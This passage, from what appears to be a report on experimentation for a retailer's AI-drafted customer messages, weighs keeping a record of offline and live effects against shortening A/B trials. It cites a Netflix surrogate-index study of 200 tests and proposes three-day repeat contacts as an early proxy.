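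The retailer can also start the record that Schultzberg's rule requires. For each change, it would note the type, the offline and live effects with their standard errors, and any offline check the change had to pass first. With five trials a year, the retailer would need 20 years to collect 100 changes, and by then the early results would be weak evidence about current models. For a company of this size, the rule is mainly useful for judging how much evidence a supplier would need before claiming that its offline scores make trials unnecessary.

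Shortening the trials is more realistic. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked whether Netflix could predict the results of 63-day trials from their first 14 days. The predictions and the full trials led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the shorter method would have missed between a fifth and a third of the versions worth launching. The retailer could likewise check whether repeat contacts after three days predict those after seven. Unlike an offline score, the three-day measure comes from real customers who received the new drafts.
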